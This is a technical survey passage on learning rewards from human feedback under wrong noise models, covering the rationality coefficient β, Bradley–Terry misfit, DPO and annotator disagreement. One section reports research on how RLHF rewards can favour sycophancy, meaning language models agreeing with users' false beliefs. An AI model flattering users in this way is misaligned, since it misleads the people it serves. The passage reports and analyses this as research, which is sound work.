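In this set-up, the scaling identity holds exactly for comparisons and for stops. It doesn't hold exactly for demonstrations, because their formula includes a bonus for random behaviour that doesn't scale with the reward. In any case, the learner can't rescale the reward, because the reward vector has a fixed length.

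Three learners received the same feedback. The default learner assumed β = 1, the oracle used the true value, and the fitted learner estimated β in a calibration phase. In that phase, the person pursued four reward functions that were given to the learner, and gave five pieces of feedback on each. Because the learner had these reward functions, it could separate β from the size of the weights and choose the β that made the feedback most probable. Each learner then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback.

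Ghosal and colleagues scored the result by normalised regret. The robot acts optimally for the posterior's mean reward, and the score compares what it earns under the true reward with what two other policies earn:

regret = 1 − (R_inferred − R_random) / (R_true − R_random)

A score of 0 means the robot does as well as if it had known the true reward, and a score of 1 means it does no better than a robot moving at random.

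When the feedback was very noisy, so that the default overestimated β, the default learner had much higher regret than the fitted learner and the oracle. The fitted learner performed about as well as the oracle, as expected given that its estimates of β were off by only 0.05 to 0.06 on average. When the person was more reliable than the default assumed, the default learner's regret stayed close to the oracle's.

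Underestimating β did increase a second measure of error, the squared distance between the inferred and true reward vectors. Ghosal and colleagues attribute the discrepancy between the two measures to constant shifts, which can change the numbers in a reward function without changing behaviour. The length of the vector probably contributes too. A low assumed β leaves the posterior broad, and the average of unit vectors pointing in different directions has a length below 1. A mean reward with the right direction but half the right length has a squared error of 0.25 and causes no regret.

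Ghosal and colleagues also simulated systematic biases. Fitting β helped with some of them, such as short-sightedness, but not with optimism. For a simulated person who was both short-sighted and preoccupied with extreme rewards, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.05 with a perfect model of the biases.

### Why overestimating β does more harm

Ghosal and colleagues explain the asymmetry with three propositions. The most important concerns mistakes. If the person chooses an option whose true reward falls short of the best available by an amount d, then:

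P(choice | true reward, β̂) ≤ exp(−β̂·d)

A single mistake therefore makes the true reward look exponentially less likely as the assumed β rises. In the robot-and-rug example, the careful owner loses 1 unit of reward by taking the short cut. The predicted probability of this mistake is 0.27 at an assumed β of 1, 0.047 at 3, and 0.000045 at 10.

With little data, a run of mistakes can then make the learner confident in the wrong reward. If the careful owner really chooses with β = 1, there is a 12% chance that at least three of their first five choices will be short cuts. If exactly three are, a learner that assumes β = 1 assigns a probability of 73% to the hypothesis that the owner doesn't mind the rug, and a few more choices could easily reverse this. A learner that assumes β = 10 assigns the same hypothesis a probability of 99.995%.

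According to another proposition, the robot becomes more confident as β̂, the assumed β, increases. At β̂ = 0, the feedback has no effect and the posterior equals the prior. As β̂ grows without limit, the posterior keeps only the rewards under which the person's choice was best. The proof compares these two extremes. Confidence tends to rise between them, but it need not rise at every step.

The remaining proposition states that if the person never errs, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any assumed β, which would make underestimating β safe. This does not hold in general. For example, if the person with weights (0.6, 0.8) answers one question about feature 1 correctly, the length-1 reward that makes this answer most probable is (1, 0), for every finite assumed β above zero. After unlimited correct answers to both kinds of question, the estimate is (0.71, 0.71), which gives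 the features equal weight. The error in the proof is to assume that when an option is best under the true reward, the true reward is also the best explanation for choosing it. The case for a low β therefore rests on the simulations and the exponential penalty for mistakes, and a low β can still distort the reward inferred from a very reliable person.

### Choosing which feedback to ask for

So far the learner has taken whatever feedback it was given. A robot that selects its own queries also needs β to predict how much it will learn from each one. Ghosal and colleagues measure this by expected information gain, the average KL divergence from the current beliefs to the updated ones.

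In the simulations, demonstrations were the most informative feedback only when the person was fairly rational. For noisier people, comparisons were more informative, even though β was the same for both kinds of feedback. A demonstrator selects from every possible path, and a noisy one often ends up with one of the many from which the robot can learn little. In a comparison, the robot can leave those paths out and offer two that would help it distinguish between its leading hypotheses.

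To see which use of β matters more, Ghosal and colleagues gave the robot either the true or the default values for selecting queries, and separately for interpreting the answers. This made four combinations, which they tested with different sets of real coefficients:

| | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Stops | Assumed for all | Where the correct β mattered more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | Selecting queries |
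| Second test | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10 | Interpreting answers |

In the first test, the default β overstates the reliability of demonstrations tenfold and understates that of comparisons tenfold. When the robot uses the true values to choose what to ask for, it asks for comparisons. Interpreting the answers with the default β then does little harm, because the default is too low for comparisons. In the second test, the robot mainly asks for demonstrations whether it uses the default or the true values, so the true values hardly change its selection. But the inferred reward is poor when the robot interprets the demonstrations with the default β, which overstates their reliability tenfold.

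In another variant, the default β was too high for every kind of feedback, and comparisons were the most reliable kind. The value of β then mattered both for interpreting answers and for choosing queries. If a robot picks its own queries, a wrong β can hurt it in both ways, and a value that is cautious for interpreting answers may be a poor one for choosing what to ask.

### A study with seven people

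Simulated people are Boltzmann-rational because the experimenter programs them that way. Ghosal and colleagues also recruited seven participants, aged 21 to 58, and had them give feedback in the same kind of grid. Each participant saw five reward functions, one at a time, and gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each.

The demonstrations were deliberately difficult to give. The interface advanced six steps a second, and the marker kept moving in its last direction if the participant pressed nothing. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how many steps of each path fell on each colour. The analysis treated each reward function in turn as unknown and fitted β to the feedback for the other four, which gave 35 trials.

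| Feedback | p-value for fitted against default β |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | 0.34 |
| Both, with the robot choosing | 0.0001 |

Fitting β helped when people made many mistakes but made no clear difference when they made few. It helped most when the robot could use the fitted values to decide what to ask.

The study is small, and each person's five trials are not independent, so the p-values may overstate the certainty. Calibration was possible because the participants were pursuing rewards shown on the screen. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to do elsewhere, because a designer usually can't give someone a known goal. They suggest fitting β while averaging over the unknown reward, which only works if something else fixes the reward's scale. A robot can also estimate β while it acts.

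### Tests from 2026

Bajgar and colleagues tested this again with a newer method. Their algorithm approximates the posterior with a normal distribution over the long-run values of actions and derives the rewards from those values. This is much faster than sampling and works on tasks as large as Atari games. To test β, they returned to gridworlds and simulated experts at four levels of β, ranging from random to optimal behaviour. For each expert, they trained the learner assuming each of the four levels. They ran all sixteen combinations with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, over 30 random seeds.

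The experiments measured the gap between the probabilities that the expert and the learner give to the best action. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed the expert was noisier than it really was. The effect of β changed with the amount of data, but overall, slightly underestimating β worked better than overestimating it.

It is surprising that a deliberately wrong β beat the correct one. Ramachandran and Amir's result implies that no learner can achieve a lower expected loss than one with the correct noise model if the prior matches how the rewards arise and inference is exact. The advantage must therefore have another source, possibly the normal approximation or the measure, which compares action probabilities instead of the reward lost. The experiment supports using a low β with this algorithm when data is scarce, but it is weaker evidence about Bayesian inference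 in general.

A theoretical result covers the case of plentiful data. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates. Their model of the expert has an inverse temperature that plays the role of β. In an appendix they consider a learner that assumes the wrong value. The expert then behaves exactly like one with the assumed value and a rescaled reward, as long as the rescaled reward stays within the permitted length. The resulting loss satisfies:

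loss ≤ (β/β̂ − 1)² × a constant that depends on the reward and the environments

The squared factor is 0.01 if the real coefficient is 10% above the assumed one, and 0.04 if it is 20% above. More demonstrations do not remove this loss, because they only make the learner more certain of the rescaled reward.

This is compatible with the claim that rescaling is harmless, because the two results use different measures of performance. Villin and colleagues score the learner by a value that includes a bonus for randomness, and the learner acts with the amount of randomness that is optimal for its inferred reward. Suppose the true reward difference between two options is 1, the expert has β = 1 and the learner assumes β = 3. The learner infers a difference of 1/3, and when it acts with its assumed β, it picks the better option 73% of the time, as often as the expert does. With the true reward and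 the same β, it would pick that option 95% of the time. The rescaling does not affect a learner that always picks the option with the highest inferred reward.

The quadratic bound also applies only to small errors. The proof requires the rescaled reward to be very close to the true one, and the permitted distance shrinks with the square of the task's length. For a reward vector of length 1 and the settings of the paper's experiments, including 100-step tasks, the two coefficients would have to agree to about five parts in a million. The proof does not cover a β that is wrong by a factor of ten, as in the tests by Ghosal and colleagues.

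### Is it better to underestimate β?

Ghosal and colleagues advise designers who cannot estimate β accurately to err on the low side. They also tested this with short-sighted demonstrators, where lowering the assumed β from 1 to 0.5 brought the default learner closer to the fitted one, and raising it to 5 made the default learner worse. Bajgar and colleagues' results support the advice for small samples. It makes sense when the learner has few observations, the person may be unreliable and the reward has a fixed scale, because an overestimate can then make the posterior nearly certain of a wrong reward, while an underestimate mostly makes it concentrate more slowly.

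This slowness is a drawback when each answer takes someone's time, because assuming a very low β wastes most of that time. In the robot-and-rug example, five detours in a row raise the probability of "careful" from 50% to 99.3% at an assumed β of 1, but only to 62% at a β of 0.1.

More data does not always make up for this. Suppose the person with weights (0.6, 0.8) is reliable, with β = 5, but the learner assumes β = 1 and considers only weights of length 1. The person answers 95.3% of questions about feature 1 and 98.2% of questions about feature 2 correctly. Both rates are higher than the learner's model can produce, so the learner cannot use the difference between them properly and converges to weights of about (0.68, 0.73). It would accept 1.2 units of feature 1 in place of one unit of feature 2, which the person would refuse. With the correct β, the learner would eventually find the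 right ratio. The advice therefore becomes less useful as data accumulate, and by then the learner may have enough data to estimate β instead of guessing it.

Assuming a low β also doesn't help when the noise varies between questions. In the two-question example, a learner that assumes β = 0.1 instead of 1 infers weights of (30, 10) instead of (3, 1), and still prefers the wrong feature.

If a robot chooses its own queries, a uniformly low β leads it to favour comparisons, which are more informative than demonstrations when the person is noisy. If the person is a skilled demonstrator, the robot will keep asking for comparisons when a single demonstration would give it more information. The relative reliability of each kind of feedback therefore matters as well as the overall level, and a designer can't get it right just by setting every β low.

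## Pairwise preferences that do not follow the Bradley–Terry model

Developers of language models mostly learn rewards from comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. The developer fits a reward function to many such choices, then trains the language model to produce responses with a high reward. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The fitting step usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which can be wrong in ways that no value of β corrects. People's choice rates may not follow a logistic curve, and the choices may come from annotators who want different things.

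### When the wrong curve does no harm

The link function turns a reward difference into a choice probability. In the Bradley–Terry model it is logistic. Using the wrong link often does little damage. *Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Ruud, 1983) gave conditions under which using the wrong noise distribution in a discrete-choice model does no damage. *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (Li and Duan, 1989) proved the general result that, under certain conditions, the fitted weights converge to a multiple of the true weights. The learner then gets every ratio between weights right, as it does when only β is wrong.

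They assume that a person's choice between two responses depends on the difference in their features, z, only through the true score θ·z. A learner that tries other weights b gives each comparison a score b·z. Among comparisons with the same true score, b·z varies, but this variation is unrelated to the person's choices. Because the logistic loss is convex, replacing b·z with its average over those comparisons cannot worsen the fit. If that average is always proportional to θ·z, the learner could get the same scores by using a multiple of θ as its weights, so no other direction can fit better than the true one.

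The average is proportional to θ·z if the feature differences have an elliptical distribution centred on zero, meaning that its contours of equal density are ellipses. For the normal distribution, the most familiar example, *Variable Screenings in Binary Response Regressions with Multivariate Normal Predictors* (2014) derives the constant of proportionality.

Comparison data may not look like this. Many features of a text are yes-or-no, such as whether it refuses the request, and others, such as length, are heavily skewed. Developers also choose which responses to compare. Duan and Li (1991), in *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*, point out that without the proportional average even the direction of the weights may be wrong, and they bound the error for least squares. The fitted weights also then depend on which comparisons the learner sees. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018)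 describes this general feature of misspecified regressions for the logistic case.

Suppose a person has the weights of the two-question example, (1, 2), and follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, but answers at random 20% of the time. They pick the better option in 68.5% of feature-1 questions and 80.5% of feature-2 questions. A learner that assumes a logistic curve infers weights of (0.78, 1.42), a ratio of 1.82 instead of 2. Given a choice between 1.9 units of feature 1 and one unit of feature 2, the learner would choose feature 1, but the person prefers feature 2. If the questions had normally distributed feature differences, the same learner would infer a ratio of exactly 2.

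Elliptical features would not prevent the learner's error in the original two-question example. Li and Duan's result requires one curve for all comparisons, but the person in that example answers one kind of question far more carefully than the other.

### Learning the curve from the data

A learner can also estimate the link, the curve that connects reward differences to choice rates. In *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, Kallus (2025) assumes only that this curve is increasing. For each candidate language model, one of his methods computes the reward differences the model implies and finds the increasing curve that best fits the choices. It then keeps the candidate with the highest likelihood. Because the curve is unknown, the scale of the reward cannot be determined, but the method does not need it, since the developer separately fixes how far training may move the model from its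 starting point.

The method can recover the ratio of the weights only from the right comparisons. For the person who sometimes answers at random, the two original kinds of question show only that feature 2 has the larger weight, because any positive weights with θ₂ > θ₁ fit the answers under some increasing curve. Adding trade-off questions determines the ratio. The person picks feature 2 over feature 1 in 68.5% of them, and picks the better option in feature-1 questions at the same rate. Equal rates imply equal reward differences, so θ₂ − θ₁ = θ₁, and the ratio is 2 whatever the shape of the curve. Kallus's general condition also relies on comparing reward differences. The differences among three or more responses must add up, so rich enough comparisons determine them up to a constant factor.

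Even a flexible curve has to be the same for every comparison. In the original two-question example, the person answers feature-1 questions more reliably, so any increasing curve gives feature 1 the larger weight, and the ranking is still wrong. Trade-off questions would again reveal a misfit, because no increasing curve fits both these answers and the person's preference for feature 2.

Kallus tested his methods on synthetic data and on a language model, Qwen3, and describes the experiments as a proof of concept.

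### Four responses that fit no reward

The Bradley–Terry model also fails if the choices contain a cycle. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an example with four responses to a user who holds a false belief. Responses a and b agree with the user, and c and d correct the mistake. Shapira and colleagues wanted to predict from annotators' choices whether the fitted reward would encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs.

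Their predictor is the average log-odds that an agreeing response beats a correcting one. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, this average equals the mean reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones, so a positive value means that agreeing responses earn more reward on average. In the example, the four responses make up 10%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the language model's output, and pairs appear in proportion to these shares. The fitted rates below minimise the KL divergence over all six pairs.

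| Pair | Share of mixed pairs | Agreeing response wins | Log-odds | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a against c | 12.5% | 41.4% | −0.35 | 39.7% |
| a against d | 4.2% | 12.6% | −1.94 | 50.2% |
| b against c | 62.5% | 35.6% | −0.59 | 46.9% |
| b against d | 20.8% | 98.0% | 3.89 | 57.5% |
| Weighted average | | 48.4% | 0.316 | 48.4% |

The fitted rewards are −0.27 for a, 0.02 for b, 0.15 for c and −0.28 for d. Weighted by how common each response is, they average −0.026 for the agreeing group and 0.039 for the correcting group. The gap is −0.066, so the reward favours correction even though the predictor is positive, at 0.316.

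The cause is a cycle in the annotators' preferences. They prefer b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94.4% of the time, and c to b 64.4% of the time. No set of rewards can put b far above d, d far above c, and c above b, so the fit is a compromise that predicts b beats d only 57.5% of the time.

The predicted and real win rates over all mixed pairs both average 48.4% because, at the best fit, raising the rewards of both agreeing responses together must not change the loss. This is only possible if the two averages are equal. So the fit preserves the average probability, while the predictor averages log-odds. A 98% win rate is only 48 points above even, which limits its effect on an average of probabilities, but its log-odds are almost three times those of an 80% win rate. One lopsided pair therefore makes the predictor positive even though the agreeing responses lose slightly more often than they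 win.

No reward generates these choices, so there is no true gap for either number to match, and it would be too strong to call the fitted reward simply wrong. But a developer who checks the annotators' choices with the log-odds measure would wrongly expect the reward to encourage agreement. Shapira and colleagues prove that the predictor's sign is reliable if it exceeds a threshold based on the average error of the fitted probabilities. In this example the threshold is about 8.8, far above 0.316, so the theorem does not guarantee that the sign is correct.

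They built the example to make a point, so it does not show how often real data behave this way. When they also scored agreeing and correcting responses with public reward models, the agreeing ones had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. These results show that a learned reward can favour agreement, but annotators who like agreement would produce the same results even if they followed the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

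### When the answer depends on which pairs come up

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward function and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. It treats the model's own probabilities as a reward:

implicit reward of a response = λ × ln(new probability / original probability)

Here λ controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. DPO puts these implicit rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula and maximises the likelihood of the annotators' choices. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that with plentiful data it finds the implicit reward that minimises

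Σ n(a, b) × KL(real choice rate for a and b, predicted choice rate for a and b)

where n(a, b) is the number of times annotators compared a with b. This is the KL-closest reward again, with the weights written out.

The annotators in this result follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The misspecification comes from the language model, which has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible responses, so its implicit rewards cannot take every combination of values. If they could, the minimum would be zero and the counts would not matter.

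Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with three responses whose true rewards amount to (1, 2, 0). The model has a single parameter, and raising it makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely in equal measure. Its implicit rewards therefore always have the form (s, −s, 0). Setting the slope of the weighted KL divergence to zero gives s for any mix of comparisons:

| Comparisons of 1 with 3, relative to each other pair | Implicit rewards | Ranking |
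|---|---|---|
| Equally many | (−0.43, 0.43, 0) | 2, 3, 1 |
| About 3.6 times as many | (0, 0, 0) | tied |
| 10 times as many | (0.40, −0.40, 0) | 1, 3, 2 |

The true ranking is 2, 1, 3. Annotators prefer response 1 to response 3, and the model can fit this preference only by raising s, which makes response 2 less likely. If that comparison dominates the data, DPO makes the best response the least likely one. With λ = 1 and a model that initially chooses uniformly, the average true reward falls from 1 to 0.90 in the last row. Ordinary RLHF with a free reward parameter for each response would recover (1, 2, 0) from any of these datasets and would then make response 2 more likely.

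Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a modification of DPO that adds auxiliary variables so that the implicit rewards can move in more directions. In their tests on language models, AuxDPO predicted held-out human preferences better than DPO.

When rewards are restricted, the fitted reward can contradict even a unanimous preference. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports a theorem to this effect for rewards that are linear in fixed features. To see why, suppose every annotator ranks the three responses above in the order 2, 1, 3, from best to worst. The developer samples four near-identical versions of response 1, four of response 3 and one of response 2, and annotators compare every pair. Sixteen of the comparisons are between a version of response 1 and a version of response 3, and only eight involve response 2. The fit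 gives s = 0.22, which ranks response 1 above response 2, although every annotator prefers response 2.

### Many annotators treated as one noisy person

Even when each response's reward can take any value, the Bradley–Terry model can misrepresent the preferences of a group. When annotators disagree, a learner that fits one reward for all of them treats the disagreement as noise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the learner's data, such as the annotator's identity. The paper proves that, with hidden context, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, a score from voting theory. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematical identity behind this result to Zermelo.

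The Borda count of a response is the probability that it beats another response picked at random. To derive the result, suppose all pairs come up equally often, and write σ for the logistic function. At the best fit, the loss has zero slope with respect to each reward r(a), which gives:

Σ P(a beats b) = Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)), with both sums running over every response b

Counting a comparison of a with itself adds one half to each side. The left side is then proportional to the Borda count of a, and the right side is an increasing function of the reward of a. This function is the same for every response, so a response has a higher fitted reward exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

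Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses X, Y, Z, and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. Each annotator is perfectly consistent.

| Pair | Real win rate of the first | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 60% | 42.4% |
| X against Z | 60% | 77.6% |
| Y against Z | 100% | 82.4% |

X is the first choice of a majority, so it wins a majority against each rival. But its average win rate is 60%, while Y's is 70%, because everyone prefers Y to Z. The fitted rewards are 1.55 for Y, 1.24 for X and 0 for Z, so a language model trained on them would favour Y. More annotators drawn from the same population would only make the learner more certain of this ranking.

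Z is nobody's first choice, but without it X would win by 60 to 40. X also wins if annotators compare X with Y more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. X's supporters could make X win by falsely claiming to prefer Z to Y, which would change the average win rates to 60% for X, 50% for Z and 40% for Y. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport in this way. Some developers reduce each pair to its majority label before fitting. Halpern and colleagues identify this with a different voting rule, which counts how many rivals a response defeats and would make X the winner.

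Whether the majority should win depends on what the developer wants the reward to measure. One natural target is expected utility, the average benefit to the people affected. Suppose X's supporters value X at 3, Y at 1 and Z at 0, while the others value X at 0, Y at 1 and Z at 0.5. The averages are 1.8 for X, 1 for Y and 0.2 for Z. The fitted reward ranks Y above X even though X has the higher expected utility and wins every majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

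In other cases, the fitted reward follows the majority even though this lowers average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users mostly come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Say 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. Showing it raises average utility by 1.2, but the fitted reward favours leaving it out because 80% of users prefer that. If the gain were 2 instead of 10, users would make the same choices, but showing the information would lower average utility by 0.4. No method can distinguish the two situations from these choices alone, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general theorem to that effect.

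They also show that, despite disagreement, the fitted ranking matches the ranking by expected utility if each response's utility varies around its average independently and with the same distribution, and that distribution is not too unusual. Ordinary slips of judgement might roughly meet this condition, but a disagreement between rich and poor students about financial aid does not, because it concentrates on particular responses.

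Their remedy, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of utilities for each response instead of a single value. They tested it on a public dataset in which half the labels were based on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, without including in the training data which objective each label was based on. The responses explained 53% of the variation in utility for the combined data, compared with 89% and 77% for the separate halves, so the method could detect that the labels mixed two objectives.

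They then measured how often each reward scored a harmful response above a safe one on prompts designed to elicit harm. The rate was 25.1% for an ordinary reward fitted to the combined data. Two versions of the new method did worse when responses were scored by their average estimated utility, at 30.5% and 32.1%. Scoring by a very low quantile of the estimated utilities, which penalises responses that do badly on either objective, reduced the rates to 20.3% and 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness dropped from 68.2% to about 66%. The improvement therefore came from caution about disputed responses, which the developer has to choose because the data do not determine how cautious to be.

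### Repeated labels from the same person

Annotators can also make a posterior too narrow without moving its centre. The likelihood treats all the labels as independent, but one person's labels tend to resemble each other. Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the shorter of two responses, and each annotator labels m pairs. If any two labels from the same person have correlation ρ, the variance of the average exceeds the assumed variance by a factor of:

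1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 labels per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the real standard error is √2.9 ≈ 1.7 times the assumed one. A nominal 95% interval extends 1.96 assumed standard errors on either side, or 1.15 real ones, so it covers the true average about 75% of the time.

With 100 people, 2,000 labels therefore carry as much information as about 690 independent ones. Recruiting more people narrows the interval but leaves its coverage at 75%. Collecting more labels from each person lowers coverage, to about 45% at 100 labels per person. The developer can correct the interval's width by treating each person, instead of each label, as one observation when computing the sandwich covariance.

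Independence is a standard assumption even in work on differences between annotators. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let the noise level depend on who is answering:

P(first response preferred) = σ(s(x) × reward difference)

The scale s(x) plays the role of β and depends on the annotator's characteristics x, such as age and education. Liu and colleagues estimate the scale and the reward together and derive confidence intervals for both. Their theory assumes that both functions are linear in known features, that the model is correct and that the comparisons are independent. They fix one coefficient in s(x) to determine the size of the reward.

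They checked the coverage of nominal 95% intervals on data simulated from the model:

| Comparisons | Coverage for the model's parameters | Coverage for the reward of four chosen responses |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95.8% | 91.7–94.3% |
| 400 | 94.8% | 92.2–92.3% |
| 600 | 95.2% | 94.9–95.3% |

These results show that the intervals work if the assumptions hold. They don't test what happens when annotators want different things, because the model assumes everyone has the same reward. It also doesn't allow one person to judge some features more reliably than others, as in the two-question example. Conformal reward sets get their coverage from held-out calibration data rather than from a correct noise model.

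Liu and colleagues then applied the method to PRISM, a dataset with 42,306 usable comparisons from 1,500 annotators, or about 28 each. They built the comparisons from annotators' scores for several responses to each prompt, so some comparisons share a response as well as an annotator. The true reward is unknown here, so nobody can measure coverage directly. If the within-person correlation were 0.1, the factor for 28 labels would be 3.7, and a nominal 95% interval for an average would cover the true average about 69% of the time.

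Some of the published findings would no longer be statistically significant after a correction of that size. Liu and colleagues report that fluent English speakers give slightly more reliable labels, with a coefficient of 0.009 and an interval from 0.004 to 0.014. Widening the interval by √3.7 would make it include zero. The coefficient for annotators aged 55 to 64 is 0.283 ± 0.006 and would remain clearly positive. The correlation of 0.1 is only illustrative, and the right correction could be larger for a characteristic that never varies within a person.

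Intervals can also fail because the learner ignores errors in its own predictions. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, study leaderboards that rank language models by human comparisons. They define each model's Bradley–Terry score as the one that comes closest to the real log-odds, so the score is meaningful even if the Bradley–Terry model is false. In simulations with 1,000 to 3,000 prompts, they estimated the choice probabilities by machine learning, then computed the scores as if those estimates were exact. The resulting 95% intervals covered the correct scores in only 5–9% of runs. Using the observed labels to correct the estimates raised coverage to 85–90%. On real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare language models, the uncorrected intervals shrank to almost nothing, while the scores changed little.

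## How far a nearly correct human model can shift the inferred reward

No noise model is exactly right, so a designer needs to know whether a small error in the model guarantees a small error in the inferred reward. Researchers disagree. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that a tiny model error can have a huge effect on the inferred reward. They also prove that the reward error shrinks with the model error under certain assumptions, and their conclusion is optimistic. Skalse and Abate find that reward inference is highly sensitive to small mistakes in the model. The two groups measure the distance between rewards differently and allow different sets of rewards.

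### A tiny model error with a large effect

Hong and colleagues study maximum-likelihood estimates. They measure the model error by the KL divergence from the person's real choice distribution to the modelled one, with both distributions computed for the same reward. They measure the reward error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward weights.

Their negative result, Theorem 2, applies when the person chooses from a continuum of actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any dataset, any assumed noise model and any positive number ε, there is a person whose model error is below ε in every situation and for every reward, but whose squared reward error is more than half the largest possible value.

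The proof begins with a dataset and the reward the learner will infer from it. It then constructs a true reward far from the inferred one, and a person who behaves exactly as the model predicts, except that under this true reward they favour narrow windows around the actions in the dataset. The probability density inside the windows is very high, so every action in the dataset is the person's single most likely one. But the windows can be narrow enough to make their total probability, and therefore the KL divergence, as small as desired.

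In Hong and colleagues' illustration, an action a between 0 and 1 earns a reward of a^θ·(1 − a)^(1−θ), so low actions earn more when θ is near 0 and high actions earn more when θ is near 1. The person's θ is near 0, but inside a narrow window of actions their density is a billion times what the model predicts. Suppose the window is 10⁻¹² wide and contains 0.99. The model error is only about 0.012, but a learner that observes the single action 0.99 infers a θ near 1, at the wrong end of the range.

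This person would choose an action inside the window only about once in 1,700 times. With more observations, the other choices would bring the learner's estimate back close to the true value. Hong and colleagues regard the construction as adversarial and unlikely to arise in practice. Theorem 2 allows a bad estimate from a particular finite dataset. This failure differs from the one in the two-question example, where more data makes the problem worse.

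### A bound that depends on curvature

The positive result, Theorem 3, assumes that choice probabilities are strongly log-concave in the reward weights. For some c > 0, every choice x and all weights θ and θ′ must satisfy:

ln P(x | θ′) ≤ ln P(x | θ) + slope·(θ′ − θ) − (c/2)·‖θ′ − θ‖²

In other words, the log-probability of every choice must curve downwards at a rate of at least c in every direction. Hong and colleagues then bound the reward error:

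expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence at the true reward

The bound is linear in the squared error, so halving the distance between the rewards takes a fourfold reduction in the KL divergence.

Hong and colleagues defend the assumption with the example that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla if the reward of chocolate goes up. They also give a counterexample, a small grid in which moving up is optimal when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

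The assumption fails much more widely when the reward has several features. In a comparison, the probability of an answer is a logistic function of θ·z, where z is the difference in features between the two options. The logarithm of this probability curves only in the direction of z, so no single comparison can satisfy the assumption when there are two or more weights. In a feature-1 question, for example, changing the weight of feature 2 has no effect on the probabilities, so c is zero and the bound is infinite. Even with one weight, the designer has to limit its size, because the curvature q(1 − q) approaches zero as the weight grows.

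It is enough, however, for the curvature to be positive on average over the questions. Write KL(θ) for the average divergence and θ* for the KL-closest reward, as before. If KL(θ) curves upwards at a rate of at least c in every direction, then:

KL(θ_true) ≥ KL(θ*) + (c/2)·‖θ_true − θ*‖²

Rearranging gives a bound for a learner with plentiful data:

‖θ_true − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × (KL(θ_true) − KL(θ*))

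This version requires the questions together to give information about every weight, but no single question has to. It also avoids a gap in the published proof, whose last step treats choices made under the true reward as if the person had made them under the inferred one.

### The bound in the two-question example

If the two kinds of question are equally common and no weight exceeds 3 in magnitude, the average curvature is at least half of σ(3)·(1 − σ(3)), which gives c = 0.0226. The table applies the bound to the original person, who answers with β = 3 and β = 0.5, and to two people whose noise levels are closer to the assumed value of 1.

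| Person's β for features 1 and 2 | Average KL at the true weights | Inferred weights | Squared error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 0.9 | 0.0016 | (1.1, 1.8) | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 and 0.75 | 0.019 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 3 and 0.5 | 0.126 | (3, 1) | 5 | 11.2 |

The bound holds in every row, and a small model error gives a small reward error. But in the last row, the KL divergence is about 0.13 and the squared error is 5, which equals the squared length of the true weight vector. A bound of 11.2 would allow zero weights, or even weights with the wrong signs.

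A designer may care more about the ranking of the features. The nearest weights at which the features tie are (1.5, 1.5), a squared distance of 0.5 from the true weights. The bound therefore guarantees the right ranking only if the KL divergence is below 0.0056, which requires choice rates within roughly 3 to 5 percentage points of the modelled ones.

The size of the KL divergence is by itself a poor guide to the error in the inferred reward. A model error does the most damage when a different reward can reproduce its effect on the choices. Adding the trade-off questions from the second section reduces the divergence at the true weights only from 0.126 to 0.084, but it reduces the squared error from 5 to about 0.25. Most of the remaining 0.084 is misfit that no reward can remove, and only the difference KL(θ_true) − KL(θ*), here 0.021, enters the bound.

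### Experiments with simulated and human pilots

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship between KL divergence and reward error in three gridworlds of 8 by 4 squares. The learner had to infer the reward for reaching a goal from 64 possible values between 1 and 4. The true value was 3. A waypoint offered a safer reward of 1, and 30% of moves went in an unintended direction. One simulated person underestimated this risk, and another discounted the future too steeply. Small KL divergences went with small reward errors in all three grids.

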